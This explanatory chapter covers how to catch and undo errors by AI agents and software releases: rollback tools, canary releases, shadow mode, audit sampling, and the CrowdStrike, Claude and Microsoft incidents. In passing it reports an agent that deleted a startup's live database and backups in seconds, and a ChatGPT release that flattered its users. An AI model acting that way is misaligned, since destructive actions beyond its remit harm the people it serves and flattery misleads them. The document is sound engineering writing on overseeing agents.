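In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, a system for running agents' actions and checking them afterwards. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that carries it out. With GoEX, a user can look at the result and then keep or undo it. If an action can't be undone, the system limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

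Several newer systems, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, extend this idea:

- Cordon holds outgoing actions, such as emails and payments, in an outbox until it has checked them together.
- Planarian records a compensating action for each change that an agent makes to an outside system, and carries these out if the agent has to go back.
- REVISE works out which later steps depended on something that has changed, and repeats only those.

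If a check caught the wrong tax rate on the 40 invoices before they went out, Cordon's approach would be the most useful. After they went out, Planarian could issue credit notes if someone had defined a credit note as the action that offsets an invoice.

An agent can pay a bill twice even without returning to a checkpoint. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark, agents sometimes received no confirmation that an action had worked. When they simply tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every change had a fixed reference number that let the receiving system ignore repeats.

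Restoring an earlier state, as a supercomputer does with a checkpoint, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the plan or instructions were already wrong, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. None of those runs changed outside systems, such as a bank or a customer's records, where recovery is even harder.

Even with GoEX, a user who checked the design firm's books just after the agent entered the meals would see an $800 payment, a balanced entry and a plausible category, and would probably keep the entry. If a tax auditor finds the error two years later, a compensating entry can still correct the books, but the firm will also have to amend its tax return and pay what it owes, possibly with interest.

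## Two faulty releases, and what gradual rollout can catch

The design firm had one meal in the wrong account. If the maker of its bookkeeping agent releases a version that misfiles every restaurant bill this way, thousands of firms could have the same error in their books by the next morning. Software companies limit this risk with a *staged rollout*, in which they release a new version to a few users or machines first, then to more in stages.

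### Canaries, bake time and automatic rollback

The small first step is a *canary release*, named after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, describes it as an experiment. The canary group gets the new version, everyone else stays on the old one as a control, and the company compares the two for a limited time.

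In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Sending it 5% of the traffic instead of all of it reduces the service's overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. An engineer looking at the whole service might take that 1% for ordinary noise, so Google recommends measuring each version separately, which makes the 20% stand out. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing errors before and after, because the way people use the service may differ between the two periods, for example at weekends.

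Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon, described that company's procedure in an article that AWS (2021), its cloud division, reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. A new version first runs on "one box", such as a single virtual machine, which handles at most 10% of a region's requests. It then spreads through that region, next through a busier one, and then through larger groups of regions. After each step comes a *bake time*, a wait in case a problem is slow to appear:

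| Step | Typical minimum wait |
|---|---|
| One box | 1 hour |
| Rest of the first region | 12 hours |
| Each later region or group | 2 to 4 hours |

The whole rollout usually takes four or five business days. The wait can also depend on use. For example, it may last until customers have made at least 100 requests of a certain kind.

Usually nobody watches any of this. Amazon relies instead on alarms that track failed requests, response times and processor load. If one goes off, the system performs an *automatic rollback*, which restores the previous version and often starts before the engineer on call responds. This works for problems the alarms track, but a wrong price would set off none of them, because the server that returns it has handled the request successfully.

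Staged releases prevent many failures. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The blogger paddo reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that the payments company Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of its 5,978 releases in one year. Stripe didn't say how many of those rollbacks were false alarms.

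### An update that crashed machines at once

CrowdStrike sells security software with a "sensor" that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike (2024), it released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small files specifying which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for, and these went to all customers at once.

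On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the sensor read a 21st value from a list of 20. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The defect had been in the sensor since February, but tests and earlier files hadn't exposed it because none of them made the sensor read the 21st value.

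A small first stage would almost certainly have exposed the CrowdStrike fault. If the company had started with one in a thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed, most of them within minutes. But it would have needed an alarm that didn't depend on error reports, because machines that can't start can't send them. Amazon's system allows for this by also rolling back a release when the number of requests suddenly drops to zero.

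Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet loaded it. Staff had to restart many of the others by hand and delete the file, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks for these files, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Amazon's article, published four years earlier, recommended releasing configuration changes as cautiously as code.

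### Three bugs that got past the release checks

Anthropic did use small canary groups, along with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, Anthropic explained after three bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The dates and effects in this table come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Bug | Start | Known effect | Fix or rollback |
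|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Fault in choosing the next token | 25–26 August | Wrong choices by Haiku 3.5, and probably by some other models | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

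Anthropic gives no overall share of requests for the last two bugs.

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Their later messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

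The token bug had been hidden for months. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a fast approximate method then picks out the most likely. That method sometimes dropped the best token. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault, and the workaround happened to hide this bug too. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

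Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still get the right answer on a benchmark. The evaluations were also too noisy to show a modest decline. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

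A bug that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find in an average, as an invented example shows. Suppose users mark 2% of normal answers as bad, and 4% of answers from the wrong servers. The bug then raises the overall share of bad marks from 2% to 2.016%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Anthropic would need about 12 million answers with the bug and 12 million without it. If it compared the two kinds of server directly, about 1,100 answers from each would be enough, but somebody would first have to think of dividing the answers that way.

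Users did much of the detecting. In *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page, Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a release test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and planned better tools for investigating complaints.

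### The releases of 2026, and the part agents played

Six months later, much the same thing happened to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
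- On 16 April, it told Claude to write shorter messages. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of evaluations had revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own daily use. A one-hour canary with newly opened sessions would also have missed it, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, and a coding session that someone leaves and resumes can last days. Anthropic later reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

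Anthropic has promised bake times and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. It doesn't say whether agents wrote the faulty changes.

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an agent's change passing a staged rollout and causing harm weeks later. But *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organizations had suffered outages from AI code. In a June survey cited by paddo, 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported seeing more incidents that they could trace to AI code. As paddo points out, the survey didn't follow particular changes from review to failure. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the Financial Times linked Amazon's retail outages in March to AI-assisted changes, and Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them.

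In one case, an agent certainly caused the damage, and did so immediately. In April 2026, it deleted a startup's live database and the backups of its storage volumes in nine seconds, with a single command. A staged rollout would not have prevented this, because the agent acted directly on the data and did not release any software.

The clearest delayed failure of the year was the outage of Microsoft's email and Teams services on 13 November, which Microsoft says involved no agents. According to Woodruff's summary of the company's initial report, Microsoft had released a fix in July for the servers through which users reach these services. The fix contained a bug that made servers freeze under a certain kind of load, which did not occur for over three months.

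Then Teams switched to a group of servers that it shared with email, when almost 14% of that group's capacity was already out of service and American users were reaching their busiest hours. As servers froze, the system moved their users to the remaining servers and overloaded those too. Within two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Rollback didn't help, because the faulty change was months old. A longer bake time would have helped only if it had happened to include a day when these ordinary conditions coincided.

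### How many actions it takes to see an error

Even an error that shows at once can escape a small canary if it is rare. If each action has a chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one error in n actions = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, n has to be about 3 ÷ p. An error that occurs once in 10,000 actions therefore requires a canary of about 30,000 actions. A large website handles that many requests in minutes. An agent that makes 2,000 changes a day would make only 100 of them under a 5% canary, so reaching 30,000 would take 300 days.

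That assumes somebody notices the error as soon as the agent makes it. Suppose instead that errors surface after a random delay that averages 21 days and follows an exponential distribution, like the lifetimes of security flaws in old code. Then:

share of errors surfaced after t days = 1 − e^(−t/21)

After one day, this comes to about 4.7%. The company is then looking for something that has happened and surfaced about once in 215,000 actions, and 3 divided by that rate is about 645,000. Longer waits reduce the number:

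| Wait after the actions | Errors that have surfaced | Actions for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 15 million |
| 1 day | 4.7% | 645,000 |
| 5 days | 21% | 142,000 |
| 21 days | 63% | 47,000 |
| 63 days | 95% | 32,000 |

The table assumes that the agent takes all its actions before the wait begins. If the agent instead spreads them evenly over the one-day canary, only about 2.3% of the errors have surfaced by the end, and the number doubles to about 1.3 million.

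Seeing one error also doesn't prove that the new version is worse, since the old one makes errors too. If the old version gets one action in 10,000 wrong and the new one gets two in 10,000 wrong, the company needs about 235,000 actions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every error is visible immediately.

A canary always limits how many people an error reaches while the canary lasts, but it can detect only errors that appear within the bake time. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel gives a new version to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, for six hours each. If an error becomes obvious after one hour and the company rolls back, the error has affected 5% of users for that hour instead of all of them, a 95% reduction in exposure. If the error comes to light after 21 days, the gradual rollout has prevented the equivalent of 18.6 hours of full exposure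 out of 504, a reduction of less than 4%.

### Shadow mode

A new system can also run in *shadow mode*, where it receives real inputs but its outputs don't take effect. The company compares those outputs with what the current system or person did. Google calls a version of this "traffic teeing", in which the live service answers the user while the new version gets a copy of the request. Cane (2026) points out that this gives a company the same signals as a canary without sacrificing any customer requests. Since nobody is at risk, a shadow trial can run for months.

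Tesla made the term "shadow mode" famous. When the company announced new self-driving hardware in October 2016, Elon Musk said the software would run in shadow mode while people drove. He said the cars would record when the software would have acted rightly or wrongly, and Tesla could eventually show regulators that the software was safer than a human driver.

In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a narrower use. Tesla had trained a program to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. The program ran silently in customers' cars, which recorded its wrong predictions, and Tesla used these to train it further. This works well because the other car's movement shows a second or two later whether the prediction was right, and the prediction doesn't affect that movement.

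Driving decisions have no such oracle. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the recording shows only that they disagreed. The driver may have been careless, or the software may have reacted to a shadow on the road. The recording also can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. If it would have steered 20 centimetres further left, there are no images of the road from that position. The driver also keeps correcting the car's course, so the recording can't show where a series of small errors by the software would have led.

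In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing driving programs on recorded human driving and then letting them drive in a simulator. Two programs that matched the recordings equally well could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Critics of Tesla's larger claim also object that they can't check it, because the company has apparently never published the disagreements and how it judged them. The objection is fair, though it concerns Tesla's evidence about safety more than the usefulness of shadow mode for finding training examples.

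For agents, a shadow trial can be simple. Suppose a bookkeeper classifies 1,000 transactions while an agent classifies the same ones without saving anything, and they disagree on 80. An accountant looks up the documents for those 80 and finds that the bookkeeper was right in 50 cases, the agent in 22 and neither in 8. This gives a useful comparison for far less work than checking all 1,000.

But the other 920 aren't necessarily right. If the bookkeeper and the agent both file client meals under advertising, they agree, and nobody checks the entry. An agent that learned from the bookkeeper's past entries is especially likely to repeat such errors. The accountant could check a random 100 of the agreements as well. If 2% of the 920 are wrong, there are about 18 shared errors, and the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one.

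Longer tasks are harder to shadow. A shadow agent doesn't actually send emails, so if it needs a supplier's reply to continue, the trial ends at that step. If it would have changed a price, its next query still returns the old one. Simulated services like StrongDM's can supply replies, but then the inputs are no longer entirely real. Google warns that when traffic is copied, the two versions can influence each other, for example through a shared cache that makes the new one look faster than it is. Nobody acts on a shadow agent's figures, so the trial also can't show what would have happened if a manager had used them to set a budget.

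### Looking for errors after the bake time

A company that can't wait three weeks at every stage can look for early signs of errors that would otherwise surface later. When the billing program divided by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, customers might have taken over a month to complain, but the average invoice for the same kind of order fell by 17% on the first day. An alarm that compared the canary's invoices with the control's would have caught the error before the company billed anyone else.

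Agents' logs can provide such signs too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which showed Claude shifting from researching first towards editing first. On the day of a release, a company can measure how many files its agent reads before each edit, long before any wrong edit causes trouble. This matters most where no one is watching the agent work. InfoQ quotes a user who said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but stays silent in automated work "until 3 tasks downstream".

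Early signs can mislead, however. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the version anyway. Users' first reactions to an answer are a poor sign of whether they will still think it was good advice a month later.

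Adding more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen at most. If each of 12 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there's a 46% chance that a good release sets off at least one, and engineers may start to ignore the alarms.

Another remedy is to keep perhaps 5% of customers on the old version as a control group for nine weeks, instead of moving everyone to the new one after a week. By the end of the nine weeks, about 95% of the errors in the earlier example would have surfaced. If customers on the new version then have more refunds or corrected invoices per customer, the company has evidence of a faulty release, which a short canary could not have provided.

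Such groups have drawbacks. The company must run two versions and give both of them security fixes. If it releases something every day, the comparison can show that a change in the past nine weeks did harm, but not which one. The groups can also contaminate each other. If an agent in the new group writes a wrong price into a shared database, the old version will use that price too, and both groups will get worse together. Google therefore recommends also comparing each group with a fixed standard.

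A comparison group might have helped Microsoft in a different way, by helping engineers find the cause once the failure began. For three months it would have shown no difference, because the bug had no effect in that time. But if some servers had still been running the software from before July and had kept working under the same load, engineers would have had a strong clue that the newer software was at fault. This is far from certain, because those servers might also have failed under the extra traffic.

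The last remedy is a monthly audit, which can find errors that nobody has noticed. Someone draws a random sample of work the agent finished, say, three months earlier and checks it against the original documents. By then the bank statements, customers' replies and supplier invoices have usually arrived, so the auditor has more evidence than the agent had. The auditor can use the audit trail to see which version of the agent did the work.

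By the same rule as before, a sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including an error that affects 1% of all records. The company can do much better by sampling each kind of work separately. Suppose restaurant bills make up 2% of all transactions and the agent misfiles half of them. This error affects 1% of all transactions, so a general sample needs 300 records for the same 95% chance. A sample of five restaurant bills has a 97% chance of including a misfiled one, which is enough to prompt a search for the rest. But if the agent made a mistake only once, an audit of 2% of the records has a 2% chance of finding it.
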